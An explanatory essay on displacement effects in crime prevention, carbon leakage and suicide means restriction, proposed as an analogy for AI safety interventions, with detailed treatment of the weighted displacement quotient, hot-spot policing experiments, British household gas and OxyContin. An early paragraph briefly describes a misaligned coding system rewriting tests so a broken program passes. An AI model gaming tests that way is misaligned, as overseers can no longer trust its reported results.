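# Crime displacement, carbon leakage and the balloon effect as analogies for AI safety interventions

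## What displacement is and how it is measured

Displacement occurs when a harm that has been blocked reappears at another place or time, or in another form. The term comes from criminology, where it began as an objection often raised against proposals for window locks, car-park cameras or extra patrols. *Step 12*, part of the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's manual for police analysts, words the objection as "all they do is move crime around". Economists similarly worry that a carbon tax in one country may push emissions into another, which they call carbon leakage. Researchers who study the drug trade use the term "balloon effect" when coca fields and smuggling routes shift after governments clear the old ones, as air shifts in a squeezed balloon.

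Whether an intervention is worth its cost depends on how much harm it displaces. Suppose a scheme prevents 30 burglaries on one estate. If all 30 happen on the next estate instead, the scheme has only changed who the victims are. If 6 of them do, the scheme still works, but each burglary prevented costs a quarter more than it appears to from the first estate's figures alone. If the new crimes are much worse than the old ones, even a few can leave people worse off than before.

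The same question comes up in AI safety, the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, for instance by having a chatbot write malicious software. If one company's chatbot refuses, the criminal may go to another company's. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not want, as when a coding system, told to repair a program, rewrites the tests so that the broken program passes. If developers train one unwanted behaviour out of a system, another may appear.

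How much harm moves depends partly on why people cause it. Weisburd and Green (1995), in *Measuring Immediate Spatial Displacement*, recall that for much of the twentieth century most criminologists thought opportunity mattered little. They believed that an inner drive led offenders to crime and that opportunities were almost unlimited, so closing off one achieved little. Clarke and Weisburd (1994), in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, contrast this view with rational choice theory, which holds that a thwarted offender turns to a substitute only if it offers roughly the same reward without much more risk or effort.

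Motorcycle theft in Germany fits the second view. Thefts began to fall after the authorities started fining riders without helmets in 1980. A thief who rides off without a helmet is conspicuous where the law requires one. Hesseling (1994) reports in *Displacement*, a review of 55 studies, that car thefts rose only slightly over the same period and bicycle thefts fell markedly. Bicycles are a poor substitute for motorcycles, and cars are generally harder to steal.

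### Kinds of displacement

Criminologists usually list five kinds of displacement, and some add a sixth. Most of these examples come from Hesseling, and the New York one comes from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing.

- Place: when New York police sent narcotics teams into several neighbourhoods in the early 1990s, dealers moved their sales from the kerb into the foyers of apartment buildings.
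- Time: Detroit imposed a night curfew on juveniles, and the afternoon's share of reported crime rose from 13 to 22 per cent.
- Target: from 1971 all new cars in England had to have steering-column locks. The proportion of new cars stolen fell by a factor of three, while the risk to older cars without locks almost doubled.
- Method: London post offices put up screens between cashiers and customers, and robberies fell from 266 in 1982 to 21 in 1985. Failed attempts became more common, mostly by robbers who threatened staff with guns at the screen.
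- Type of offence: on a British housing estate that fitted ground-floor security devices, thefts of vehicles and burglaries of garages went up.
- Perpetrator: police arrest a drug dealer, and another dealer takes over the customers.

Whether the sixth kind counts as displacement is disputed. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* reserves the word for changes that the same offender makes, and calls the arrival of a new one "replacement". The distinction matters less for counting harm than for studying offenders, since customers still get their drugs when a new dealer takes over. Several kinds can also occur together, as a burglar may switch to another neighbourhood, a later hour and a new way in.

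Displacement is benign when the new harm is smaller than the old, as when robbers turn to petty theft, a street drug market moves from a residential area to a remote one, or the same number of crimes is spread across many people instead of falling repeatedly on a few. It is malign when offenders turn to more serious crimes or more vulnerable victims. A count of offences does not distinguish the two, because it gives a stolen bicycle and an armed robbery the same weight.

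### Diffusion of benefits and risk compensation

An intervention sometimes also reduces harm beyond the places, people, crimes or times it covers, an effect Clarke and Weisburd named diffusion of benefits. They trace it to two causes. One is deterrence, when offenders overestimate the risk of being caught. A bus company in the north of England put live cameras on two of its 80 double-deckers and dummies on three more, and vandalism dropped sharply across the whole fleet, apparently because the children responsible did not know which buses had cameras. The other is discouragement, when the effort no longer seems worthwhile. On a British estate where burglars used to empty coin-fed gas and electricity meters, a prevention scheme replaced the meters only in homes that had already been burgled. Burglary fell across the estate, probably because burglars could no longer count on finding a meter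 full of cash.

People often mention risk compensation alongside displacement, but it is a different effect, in which people take more risk because they feel safer. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Nobody had blocked these drivers from doing anything, and they were not looking for a substitute. An AI developer could similarly release a more capable model than it otherwise would because it trusts its safety measures. Either effect can reduce or cancel the gain from an intervention, but an evaluator has to look for them in different places. Risk compensation happens among the people the measure protects, so it makes the direct effect smaller than expected, whereas displacement leaves the direct effect looking undiminished and causes a loss elsewhere.

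### The weighted displacement quotient and the leakage rate

To measure displacement from one place to another, an evaluator needs crime counts for three areas, before and after the intervention. A is the treated area. B is a neighbouring area, the likeliest destination for any crime that moves. C is a control area, too far off for the scheme to affect, which shows what crime was doing generally. Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson combined the three in 2003 into the weighted displacement quotient, or WDQ, which Ratcliffe and Breen (2011), in *Crime Diffusion and Displacement*, write as follows, with 0 for the period before and 1 for the period after:

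WDQ = (B1/C1 − B0/C0) / (A1/C1 − A0/C0)

The denominator is the change in the treated area relative to the control, and it is negative if the scheme worked. The numerator is the same calculation for the neighbouring area.

| WDQ | What happened next door |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | Crime fell by more than in the treated area |
| Between 0 and 1 | Crime fell, but by less than in the treated area |
| 0 | No displacement and no diffusion |
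| Between 0 and −1 | Crime rose, but by less than it fell in the treated area |
| −1 | Crime rose by as much as it fell in the treated area |
| Below −1 | Crime rose by more, so the scheme did worse than nothing |

These readings hold only if crime in the treated area fell relative to the control. If it rose, the denominator becomes positive and the signs reverse. If it barely changed, the denominator is close to zero and the quotient can take almost any value.

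Climate policy usually uses a simpler measure. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations panel on climate science, defines carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries that act, divided by the reduction inside them. The same ratio works for any harm that can be counted. In this general form, the leakage rate, L, is the number of units of harm added elsewhere for each unit prevented. If an evaluator uses a single control area to estimate both changes, L equals the WDQ with its sign reversed.

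Neither number takes account of how bad the displaced acts are. For that one needs relative harm, h, the harm done by one displaced act divided by the harm that the prevented act would have done. If a scheme prevents N acts, then L × N acts appear elsewhere, each h times as harmful, and the share of the benefit that survives is

1 − L × h

Emissions do the same damage to the climate wherever they occur (Pirlot 2024, *Carbon Leakage and International Climate Change Law*), so h is 1 for carbon, but it can take almost any value for crime.

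In an invented example, burglaries in area A fall from 100 to 70, those in area B rise from 100 to 106, and those in area C stay at 100. The WDQ is 0.06 divided by −0.30, or −0.2, and L is 6 divided by 30, or 0.2. If the displaced burglaries are as harmful as the ones prevented, 80 per cent of the benefit remains. If they are half as harmful, 90 per cent remains. If they are five times as harmful, no benefit remains (0.2 × 5 = 1). If they are more harmful than that, the scheme does net harm, even though it has cut total burglaries by 24.

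The WDQ depends heavily on the control area. If burglaries in C rose from 100 to 110 while the figures for A and B stayed the same, B would also have reached 110 by following the general trend. Its 106 would then be an improvement, and the WDQ would be +0.1. If C fell to 90 instead, the WDQ would be −0.8, and most of the gain would be lost. Hesseling describes a real case of this kind. During a police campaign in Washington, reported offences fell by 4,039 in the city and rose by 1,818 in the suburbs. L was 0.45 if the campaign caused the whole suburban rise, but it may have been zero if suburban crime was growing anyway. The campaign's evaluators concluded that no crime had moved to the suburbs.

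### Limits of measurement

Chance is a problem even with a good control. If burglaries occur independently of one another, a count of about 100 typically varies by about 10 through chance alone, and the difference between two such counts by about 14. The rise of 6 in the example is well within that range. The data are also compatible with a true rise of 30 in area B, which would cancel the scheme's whole effect, or a true fall of 20. *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing* (Cahill, 2011) accordingly treats the WDQ's results as only descriptive, though it recommends the measure to practitioners for its simplicity.

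Displacement is harder to detect in a larger neighbouring area. Weisburd and Green looked for it after an experiment in Minneapolis in which police sent extra patrols to small clusters of addresses with many emergency calls. At one cluster, a change of 49 calls from one year to the next was statistically significant. The two blocks around it produced 1,116 calls a year, so if all 49 had moved there, the total would have risen by about 4 per cent, which is hard to tell from ordinary variation. A smaller zone would make a shift easier to see, but would miss offenders who moved three blocks away. Displacement and diffusion can also cancel out within the same zone, making it look as though neither occurred.

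Drawing a circle around the treated area is a crude way to choose B. Ratcliffe and Breen point out that a river, a park or a busy road may mark the edge of the area where an offender feels comfortable, so a circle can include streets offenders wouldn't move to. It can also miss the place they do move to. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement* gives the example of trouble that shifts from one park to another several blocks away, and advises evaluators to measure both.

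Changes of method or offence are even harder to track. Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations containing 572 separate checks for displacement. According to a table from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, 47 per cent of these checks concerned place, 24 per cent type of offence, 14 per cent target, 9 per cent method and 5 per cent time. Evaluators found displacement in 23 per cent of the checks on place and 36 per cent of those on time, so the less studied kinds are not obviously rarer. The gap between the two figures may mean only that people check the timing of crimes when they already suspect a shift. The criminologist Ken Pease, quoted by Clarke and Weisburd, concluded that "even total displacement would be undetectable" in the worst case, where some burglars turn to robbery, some to cheque fraud and some to drug dealing.

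Displacement or diffusion may also contaminate the control area. Suppose that in the invented example the 6 displaced burglaries had gone to area C, and B had stayed at 100. The evaluator would credit the scheme with preventing 36 burglaries instead of 30. Because B held steady while the control rose, the evaluator would also infer diffusion to B, with a WDQ of about +0.17, even though the scheme had displaced 6 burglaries. Diffusion into the control area would instead hide part of the scheme's success. Studies of closed-circuit television in London Underground stations faced this difficulty. In one evaluation, thefts and robberies also fell at nearby stations without cameras. The researchers attributed this to coincidence, but Clarke and Weisburd think diffusion could equally explain it. Hesseling cites another analysis, of four stations with cameras, which concluded that some crime had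 moved to stations without them.

The length of the follow-up also affects what an evaluation finds. Most evaluations of crime prevention follow events for less than two years, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, and offenders may take longer than that to find a substitute. Benefits can also fade. When New York put extra police on the subway at night in 1965, daytime robberies fell too, but that gain wore off after about eight months, so an evaluation that stopped at six months would have reported lasting diffusion.

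Observers can also see displacement where none has occurred. After police in Newport News, Virginia, closed a street-corner marijuana market, some officers said that the dealers had simply moved to a nearby corner. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, colleagues who looked more closely found that the dealers on that corner were different people, who sold heroin and had been there since before the marijuana market opened. Still, Weisburd and Green thought that studies of small high-crime areas were biased towards finding no displacement, because researchers design them to detect the direct effect and ask about displacement afterwards. They proposed designing studies to measure displacement from the start, using interventions already known to work and places with enough crime, in both the treated and the surrounding areas, to detect a shift.

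## Extra policing on high-crime streets

Experiments with police patrols come closest to the kind of study that Weisburd and Green had in mind. Crime clusters on a few streets. In Bogotá, Colombia, 2 per cent of streets accounted for every murder and a quarter of all other reported crime between 2012 and 2015, according to *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2017). Many police forces send extra officers to the streets with the most crime, which criminologists call hot-spot policing. A city can pick these streets by lottery, which lets researchers compare them with similar streets that kept their usual patrols and then check whether crime changed on nearby streets.

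### Why offenders may stay put

Displacement is not always total. The criminologist Nick Tilley argues this by asking whether crime would rise if everyone got rid of their locks, alarms and guards. Anyone who thinks it would has accepted that the amount of crime depends on security, so adding security should be able to reduce it. This answers the view, once held by most criminologists, that crime comes from an inner drive that has to find an outlet, which would mean that nearly all of it moves elsewhere when blocked. The argument doesn't show how much displacement to expect in a given case.

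In interviews that Trevor Bennett and Richard Wright published in 1984, 43 per cent of burglars said they would look for another opportunity if something prevented them from committing an offence. Some of the others took the setback as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day. The 43 per cent is a sizeable share, but it reflects what burglars said they would do, and some who went looking would have found nothing.

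Offenders may stay put partly because they know the areas around their homes, workplaces and regular haunts, and the routes between them. Elsewhere they cannot easily judge what is worth stealing or who might be watching. John Eck proposed in 1993 that offenders become less likely to take an opportunity the further it is from places they already know. Those places can be far apart, however. Wim Bernasco found in 2010 that people who had left prison tended to offend near their former homes as well as their current ones. A burglar who abandons one estate could therefore start offending on an estate across the city where he used to live.

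Moving also takes effort, which may exceed the gain, particularly for petty theft. After police cracked down on prostitution in a London park, women told the researcher Roger Matthews that they had stopped working instead of moving, because the obvious alternative area was too far away.

Some crime also depends on features of a particular place. Patricia and Paul Brantingham distinguish places that attract offenders from places that generate crime. Thieves may seek out a street with a cheque-cashing shop because people there carry cash. A railway station has a lot of crime mainly because many people pass through it, and a few of them commit crimes they had not planned. If the police secure the station, those few have no plan to carry out elsewhere. Thieves kept away from the cheque-cashing shop may well want to move, but they need another place like it.

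Extra policing can also reduce crime on the surrounding streets, an effect called diffusion of benefits. Offenders may be deterred there because they cannot see where the extra patrols end, or discouraged because those streets may not be worth the trip without the hot spot. If diffusion depends on uncertainty about the boundary, it should be strongest right next to the treated area. Two studies that counted crime in successive rings around prevention schemes did find that the benefit faded with distance. Diffusion and displacement can also happen together. For example, burglars may stop breaking into buildings across a wider area than the scheme covers, but start breaking into cars there.

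### Drug and prostitution markets in Jersey City

Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues (2010) believe their *Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study* was the first study with displacement as its main outcome. They worked with the police of Jersey City, New Jersey, at one site with heavy street prostitution and another with drug dealing and violence. They chose crimes that people commit for money because they expected these offenders to feel pressure to carry on somewhere. They marked out two rings around each site, one next to it and one further away, with enough crime that a fall could be detected but not so much that a rise would be hidden. A third site, for burglary, dropped out because the police did not apply the planned tactics consistently.

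The police did much more than patrol. At the prostitution site, two full-time officers made arrests, undercover policewomen caught clients in seven operations, the city fenced off a wooded area, and community groups offered social services and drug treatment. At the drug site, a nine-officer narcotics team moved into an area that previously had two officers, and prosecutors fast-tracked cases against 21 repeat violent offenders. The rings got nothing extra, and officers carried maps of the boundary and had to justify any arrest they made beyond it.

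Twelve trained observers watched individual blocks for 20 minutes at a time, on more than 6,000 occasions before, during and after the campaign. At the prostitution site, the average fell from three incidents per observation before the campaign to one in the first month. The average also fell in both rings, by 38 to 64 per cent depending on the ring and the period, after an adjustment for city-wide trends. Most of these falls were statistically significant.

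At the drug site, visible drug activity fell by 55 per cent in the first month. It also fell in the rings, by an adjusted 33 to 80 per cent, but the rings had seen so little dealing to begin with that none of these falls was significant at the 5 per cent level. Disorder, such as public drinking and loud disputes, fell significantly in both rings, by 43 to 64 per cent.

Interviews with people arrested at the two sites help explain why so few moved. Only three of the prostitutes (9.7 per cent) and six people from the drug site (11.8 per cent) said they had moved their business elsewhere. Most lived near where they worked. Prostitutes preferred streets where they knew someone who could help them if a client turned dangerous. Dealers feared the people who already controlled other areas. One said, "You can't deal in areas you aren't living in; it ain't your turf".

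The interviews also revealed displacement that the observers could not have seen, because some women had begun arranging to meet clients in advance so that they could stay off the street. Some of the prostitution that seemed to have stopped, both on the targeted streets and in the rings, may therefore have continued out of sight. Weisburd and colleagues also think that some of the people arrested on the targeted streets had been active in the rings too. If so, the arrests would have reduced crime in the rings even if nobody still at large had changed their behaviour. With only two sites, and no comparison site for either, the results depend heavily on the adjustment for city-wide trends.

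### Reviews of the evidence

Other studies mostly agree that displacement is partial. Guerette and Bowers's 2009 review covered 102 evaluations of situational prevention, which changes the setting in which a crime might happen through measures such as locks, lighting and screens. The evaluators found displacement in 26 per cent of their checks for it and diffusion in 27 per cent. These percentages don't show how much crime shifted, so Guerette and Bowers also calculated the weighted displacement quotient for the 13 studies with suitable data. Where crime moved, it cancelled only part of the gain, and diffusion was slightly more likely than displacement. Shane Johnson and colleagues reached a similar result in an updated review in 2012.

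Reviews of policing support the same conclusion. Kate Bowers and colleagues (2011) pooled 16 evaluations of police work focused on particular areas. They estimated effects on the treated areas and their surroundings separately, and concluded that diffusion was at least as likely as displacement. Diffusion was most likely where crime had clearly fallen in the treated area, where the evaluators had used a randomised design, and where the police had practised problem-oriented policing, which means analysing and tackling the causes of a local problem as well as making arrests. Cody Telep and colleagues (2014) looked at interventions in larger areas, where an offender would have to travel further to escape the police, and also found diffusion at least as likely as displacement.

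*Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) is the largest of these reviews. It covers 65 studies, 51 of them from the United States, with 78 tests of hot-spot policing. Evaluators reported a noteworthy fall in crime or disorder in 62 of the tests. The average effect on the treated places was small but statistically significant, and it was smaller in randomised experiments than in other designs. Where researchers had measured effects nearby, Braga and colleagues again found diffusion more likely than displacement. In the 2014 version of the review, crime near the treated places fell by an average of about 0.1 standard deviations. However, several of the reviews draw on the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had used separate data.

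Blattman and colleagues doubt that the evidence for diffusion is as precise as it looks. Of the 13 estimates of nearby effects in the 2014 review, 8 had p-values below 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce such an extreme result less than once in a thousand tries. Yet the typical study among those 8 had fewer than 30 treated and comparison places combined. Their own experiment covered 1,919 streets and never came near such precision. They suspect that many older studies treated places as statistically independent when they were not, which makes estimates look more certain than they are. Some studies also searched for displacement only within a block or two, or only after the extra policing had ended. Blattman and colleagues did not recalculate the average and do not dispute that it points towards diffusion, but they argue that the true range of uncertainty could include substantial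 displacement.

### City-wide experiments in Colombia

The Bogotá experiment began in 2016, when a new mayor wanted more police on the worst streets but could not get more officers. The city chose by lottery which of the 1,919 streets would get extra attention. For eight months, 756 of them received an average of 77 minutes of patrol a day on top of the usual 92. The city also assigned 201 streets to better municipal services, mainly clearing rubbish and repairing street lights, and 75 of these also received extra patrols. Each police team covered about 130 streets and spent the additional time on no more than two, so its other streets lost only about a minute a day each.

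In a dense city, many of the streets that would normally serve as controls are close enough to a treated street to receive its displaced crime. In a later version of the paper, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019) describe dealing with this by sorting untreated streets into three bands: within 250 metres of a treated street, from 250 to 500 metres, and beyond 500 metres. Crime did not differ significantly between the two outer bands, so, under a rule set in advance, they merged them to form the control. The spillover is the difference between crime in the inner band and crime in this control.

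That comparison alone would be misleading, because streets in the busy centre have more crime and are likely to be near a treated street however the lottery comes out. The researchers therefore re-ran the lottery on a computer thousands of times to find each street's chance of landing in each band, and gave more weight to streets that had landed in a band that was unlikely for them. They also used the simulated lotteries to see how large an effect could appear by chance. Without these corrections, the estimated spillovers were much larger and highly significant.

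On the treated streets, reported crime fell by 13 per cent with extra patrols and by 18 per cent with better municipal services, but neither fall was statistically significant. On the 75 streets that received both, it fell by 57 per cent. That result is fragile, because those streets started with more crime and the fall was significant only after adjusting for such differences. The estimated citywide changes in reported crimes over the eight months were as follows.

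| | Treated streets | Streets within 250 metres | Net change | 95% interval for the net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All crime | −101 | +914 | +813 | −914 to +1,926 |
| Property crime | −42 | +1,031 | +990 | −316 to +1,941 |
| Violent crime | −60 | −117 | −177 | −894 to +347 |

Taken literally, these figures give a leakage rate of 9, meaning nine extra crimes nearby for every one prevented. The rate for property crime alone would be about 25. Displacement is a poor explanation for ratios this high, since a thief who moves to the next street has no obvious reason to steal nine times as often there.

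Chance may account for much of the rise. The estimated effect of extra patrols is only 0.017 additional crimes per nearby street, which adds up to 872 crimes because 52,095 streets were within range. If patrols had no effect on nearby streets, a result this large would turn up about 11 per cent of the time. The estimate is also close to the smallest spillover the experiment was designed to detect. If all 101 crimes prevented on the treated streets had moved to nearby streets, the rise per street would have been about a ninth as large, far too small to detect. Despite its size, the experiment therefore cannot distinguish complete displacement from none.

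In the published article, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021) conclude that they can rule out a fall of more than 2 per cent in Bogotá's total crime. The streets in the experiment averaged about 1.2 reported crimes each over the eight months, so the 882 treated streets would have had roughly 1,000 of the city's 40,000 or so. Even if the police had stopped every crime on those streets and displaced none, the total would have fallen by only 2 or 3 per cent. The finding is therefore mainly evidence against a large diffusion of benefits to the surrounding streets, which the mayor's advisers had reason to expect from the earlier research. On a broader index that included residents' sense of safety, the average spillover in the 2014 review was barely inside the range compatible with the Bogotá data.

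The results from Medellín, Colombia, were more favourable. In *Hot spots policing in a high crime environment*, Collazos, García and colleagues identified 967 high-crime streets and randomly assigned 384 of them to six months of extra patrols, amounting to 50 to 70 minutes a day. On the treated streets, car thefts fell but other crimes did not change measurably. The researchers found no displacement. Car thefts also fell at nearby hot spots, and assaults fell on nearby streets that were not hot spots. They estimate that car thefts across the city dropped by about 11 per cent. Because they tested several kinds of crime, one or two of these improvements could be due to chance. Blattman and colleagues note that the Medellín estimates for crime as a whole are too uncertain to rule out some displacement.

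Two differences between the cities might have affected the results. Medellín has about 60 per cent more police per resident than Bogotá, and it has highly organised gangs operating throughout the city. The direction of either effect is hard to predict, and two experiments are too few to determine it.

The way police intervene may matter as much as the city. In Bogotá, the extra patrols did not lead to more arrests, so the offenders they deterred were free to go elsewhere. The Jersey City police, by contrast, removed many offenders from the streets. Studies of round-the-clock policing in parts of London and Buenos Aires, a far heavier presence than Bogotá's, also found no displacement. When a city hires more officers instead of moving existing ones, total crime usually falls. Blattman and colleagues suggest that a larger force raises the risk of getting caught on every street, which leaves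 determined offenders with fewer safe places to go. They also suggest patrolling clusters of neighbouring streets together, so that offenders would have to travel further to avoid the police.

### Planned and impulsive crimes

Blattman and colleagues offer an explanation for the contrast between property and violent crime in Bogotá. A thief driven off by a patrol still wants money, so he tries another street, while a drunk about to start a fight may have calmed down by the time the police leave. Much of the city's violence does seem to be impulsive. The mayor's office attributed 81 per cent of homicides in 2015 to fights, 12 per cent to contract killings and 5 per cent to robberies. The researchers also counted violent robberies as property crimes, which makes their division closer to one between planned and impulsive acts.

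If the explanation is right, it would help predict which harms will move in other fields as well as policing. But the statistical evidence for it is weak. Neither the rise in property crime nor the fall in violent crime is statistically significant. The difference between them is borderline (p = 0.071), and the researchers did not adjust for the number of subgroups they tested. The estimate for property crime also depends on how they modelled distance. When they counted the treated streets within 250 metres, instead of only checking whether there was one, the rise near extra patrols disappeared. Two models in which the effect faded gradually with distance still showed a rise, but it could easily be due to chance.

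Separating the two interventions weakens the case further. Extra patrols prevented an estimated 50 violent crimes on the treated streets, but nearby streets had 66 more, so the patrols did not reduce violence overall. The net fall in violent crime comes almost entirely from an estimated 183 fewer offences near streets with better municipal services. Yet city contractors cleaned only 74 of the 123 streets that needed it, and residents of the treated streets were hardly more likely than others to notice an improvement. Such small changes seem unlikely to have prevented so much violence up to 250 metres away, and the effect vanished in the models with gradual fading.

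Evidence from other places is mixed. Two studies that Blattman and colleagues cite fit their explanation. In Mexico, Melissa Dell found that drug trafficking moved to neighbouring municipalities after enforcement increased. In India, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues found that drunk drivers avoided police checkpoints by taking other roads. Drunk drivers aren't after profit, but they still have to get home, which suggests that displacement depends more on whether the motive persists than on whether it is financial.

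The results from Jersey City and Medellín fit less well. Drug dealing and prostitution are ways of making a living, and the Jersey City researchers chose to study them because they expected the people involved to continue, but hardly anyone moved. Car theft is usually planned too, and in Medellín it fell both on the streets that got extra policing and at nearby hot spots.

A persistent motive may make someone look for a substitute, but it doesn't ensure that they have one. Traffickers in Mexico had other routes, and drunk drivers in India had other roads. A dealer in Jersey City who tried another corner risked getting killed by the people who already worked there. If so, whether planned crimes move depends on whether offenders have a good alternative within reach. None of these experiments varied the motive and the alternatives separately, so the idea remains untested.

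## Removing one means of harm: British household gas and OxyContin

Unlike patrols, which protect particular streets, a change to a product can remove one means of harm from a whole country, though other means usually remain. Two such changes had almost opposite results. When Britain's gas industry replaced poisonous household gas in the 1960s and 1970s, suicides in England and Wales fell by about a third. When an American drug company made the painkiller OxyContin harder to misuse in 2010, heroin deaths began to climb within weeks, and total overdose deaths do not seem to have fallen. Because officials record the cause of every death, researchers can check whether one method replaced another, which they can seldom do for crime.

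### Household gas in England and Wales

British household gas was originally made from coal and was poisonous. The industry began making it from oil, which reduced the poison, and then switched to natural gas from the North Sea, which contains none. Ronald Clarke, a criminologist in the government's research unit at the time, recalled in 2012 that the purpose was to save money. The change is more useful as evidence because the industry did not choose its timing with suicide in mind. Governments often act on a problem when it is at its worst, and it may then ease by itself.

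Clarke and Pat Mayhew used suicide as a hard test of the view that blocked offenders simply find other opportunities. Most people see suicide as the result of strong inner motives. Clarke and Mayhew argued that if removing one opportunity could prevent even suicide, the same should be true of crime, most of which has weaker motives. *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reported that annual suicides fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while they kept rising in most other European countries. Gas accounted for 40 per cent of the deaths in 1963 and almost none in 1975. Year by year, gas suicides fell in step with the gas's toxicity.

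The table's figure for 1963 is theirs. The figures for 1958 and 1977 come from *Controlling Crime Facilitators*, David Lester's review of research on restricting lethal means, and those for 1964 to 1973 come from a minister's answer in the UK Parliament.

| Year | All suicides | Household gas | Other means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 5,298 | 2,637 | 2,661 |
| 1963 | 5,714 | about 2,300 | about 3,400 |
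| 1964 | 5,492 | 2,089 | 3,403 |
| 1965 | 5,091 | 1,708 | 3,383 |
| 1966 | 4,928 | 1,599 | 3,329 |
| 1967 | 4,669 | 1,354 | 3,315 |
| 1968 | 4,584 | 988 | 3,596 |
| 1969 | 4,326 | 790 | 3,536 |
| 1970 | 3,940 | 511 | 3,429 |
| 1971 | 3,945 | 346 | 3,599 |
| 1972 | 3,770 | 197 | 3,573 |
| 1973 (provisional) | 3,821 | 143 | 3,678 |
| 1977 | 3,944 | 8 | 3,936 |

The amount of displacement these figures imply depends on the years compared. From 1964 to 1973, gas deaths fell by 1,946 and deaths by other means rose by 275. If the whole rise was displacement, the leakage rate was 0.14. For 1958 to 1977, the same calculation gives 0.48.

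The higher figure probably overstates displacement. Between 1958 and 1963, deaths by other means rose by around 750 while gas deaths fell by only about 350, so more than half of that rise must have had another cause. The lower figure may also be too high, because the rise after 1964 is no larger than the jump in a single year, 1968, when a new international classification of causes of death was adopted that may have affected the count. In *The coal gas story*, Kreitman (1976) considered the reclassification and other possible explanations, such as better psychiatric services, and concluded that the safer gas was the likely cause of the fall in gas deaths.

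However, no control area shows how many deaths by other means there would have been if the gas had stayed the same. Doctors prescribed fewer dangerous sedatives in these years, which should have reduced deaths by other means and could have hidden some displacement. Clarke and Mayhew presented their study as the clearest demonstration so far that blocking opportunities does not displace even deeply motivated acts. Clarke later wrote that there was "little displacement", which fits the figures better.

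Some groups switched methods more than others. From 1964 to 1973, men's suicides by other means rose by 19 for every 100 fewer gas suicides, and women's by 8. Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel (2000), in *Method availability and the prevention of suicide*, used data from 1950 onward, adjusted for changes in the age of the population, and found that the pattern varied by age as well as sex. Among women and younger men, a rise in suicides by one other method partly offset the fall in gas suicides. Among older men that rise was slight, and suicides by all the remaining methods fell, so a total for all men combines two different patterns. Kreitman had noticed in 1976 that non-gas suicides had risen markedly in some groups.

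### Results in other countries

Several other countries made their household gas safer. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* compared death rates before and after such changes. Gas suicides fell in all 13 countries for which the change could be calculated. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, a later overview of such reviews, reports that suicides by other means rose in eight of these countries, by between 24 and 66 per cent, fell in two and did not change in three. For England and Wales, the first paper gives a rise of 28 per cent, probably because it dates the change from 1958 and so includes the steep rise of the next five years.

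In a before-and-after comparison, any upward trend in suicides by other means looks like switching. Scottish suicides by other means rose by 57 per cent on this measure, but a 1992 regression analysis by Lester and a colleague found no apparent displacement there. A similar analysis of the Netherlands did find some. Total suicides did not fall in either country. Clarke and Mayhew (1989) argued in *Crime as Opportunity* that suicide was already increasing in both for other reasons, which masked the benefit of safer gas. Lester also saw signs that when gas became safer in the United States in the 1950s, men switched to another method but women did not, so the British pattern by sex does not hold everywhere.

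The wider record on poisons is mixed too. *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* summarises a review by Lim and colleagues of 62 evaluations from 26 countries, including evaluations of restrictions on pesticides and medicines. Suicides by the restricted means fell by a median of 1.18 per 100,000 people, but all suicides fell by a median of only 0.09, with the middle half of results ranging from a fall of 2.22 to a rise of 1.65. Substitution could explain the gap between the medians, but so could unrelated trends, which affect total suicides far more than they affect suicides by one method. Britain's result was unusually clear partly because gas had accounted for so many of its suicides.

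### OxyContin and heroin

Felson and Clarke (1998) told British police and local authorities in *Opportunity Makes the Thief* that no study had found complete displacement. Displacement may have been complete in the case of OxyContin.

In 1996 Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin, a slow-release pill containing enough of the opioid oxycodone for 12 hours of pain relief. Crushing the pill released the whole dose at once, and OxyContin became one of the most widely misused drugs in the United States. In August 2010 the company replaced the original, without public notice, with a pill that was much harder to crush. Between 2010 and 2014, the share of Americans who told a national survey that they had misused OxyContin in the past year fell by about 40 per cent, while the heroin death rate rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000.

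The timing alone does not prove that the new pill was responsible, because states and the federal government were also tightening the supply of opioids. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, therefore compared states. The new pill should have made more difference where more people had misused the old one, and between 2004 and 2009 the misuse rate ranged from 0.26 per cent of people in Illinois to 1.15 per cent in Rhode Island. In simplified notation, they estimated

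Y(s,t) = a(s) + g(t) + d(t) × M(s) + e(s,t)

Y is heroin deaths per 100,000 in state s and year t. The term a(s) accounts for lasting differences between states, g(t) accounts for nationwide changes such as cheaper heroin, and e(s,t) is the unexplained remainder. M is the state's misuse rate before 2010. The quantity of interest, d(t), is the extra change in the heroin death rate between 2009 and year t for each additional percentage point of M.

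Before the reformulation, d(t) stayed close to zero, so states with high and low OxyContin misuse had followed the same trend. Afterward, d(t) rose sharply and was still rising in 2013. By then, each additional percentage point of misuse before the reformulation was associated with a further 0.8-point fall in misuse and 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 for each percentage point of misuse that the new pill removed.

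Alpert and colleagues tested several other explanations for the rise in heroin deaths. General painkiller misuse did not predict a rise once they accounted for OxyContin, which is evidence against policies aimed at all opioids as the cause. Heroin prices did not fall faster in states with more OxyContin misuse, and cocaine deaths did not follow a similar pattern. The result also held when they excluded Florida, where authorities were closing "pill mills", clinics that prescribed and sold opioids on the spot.

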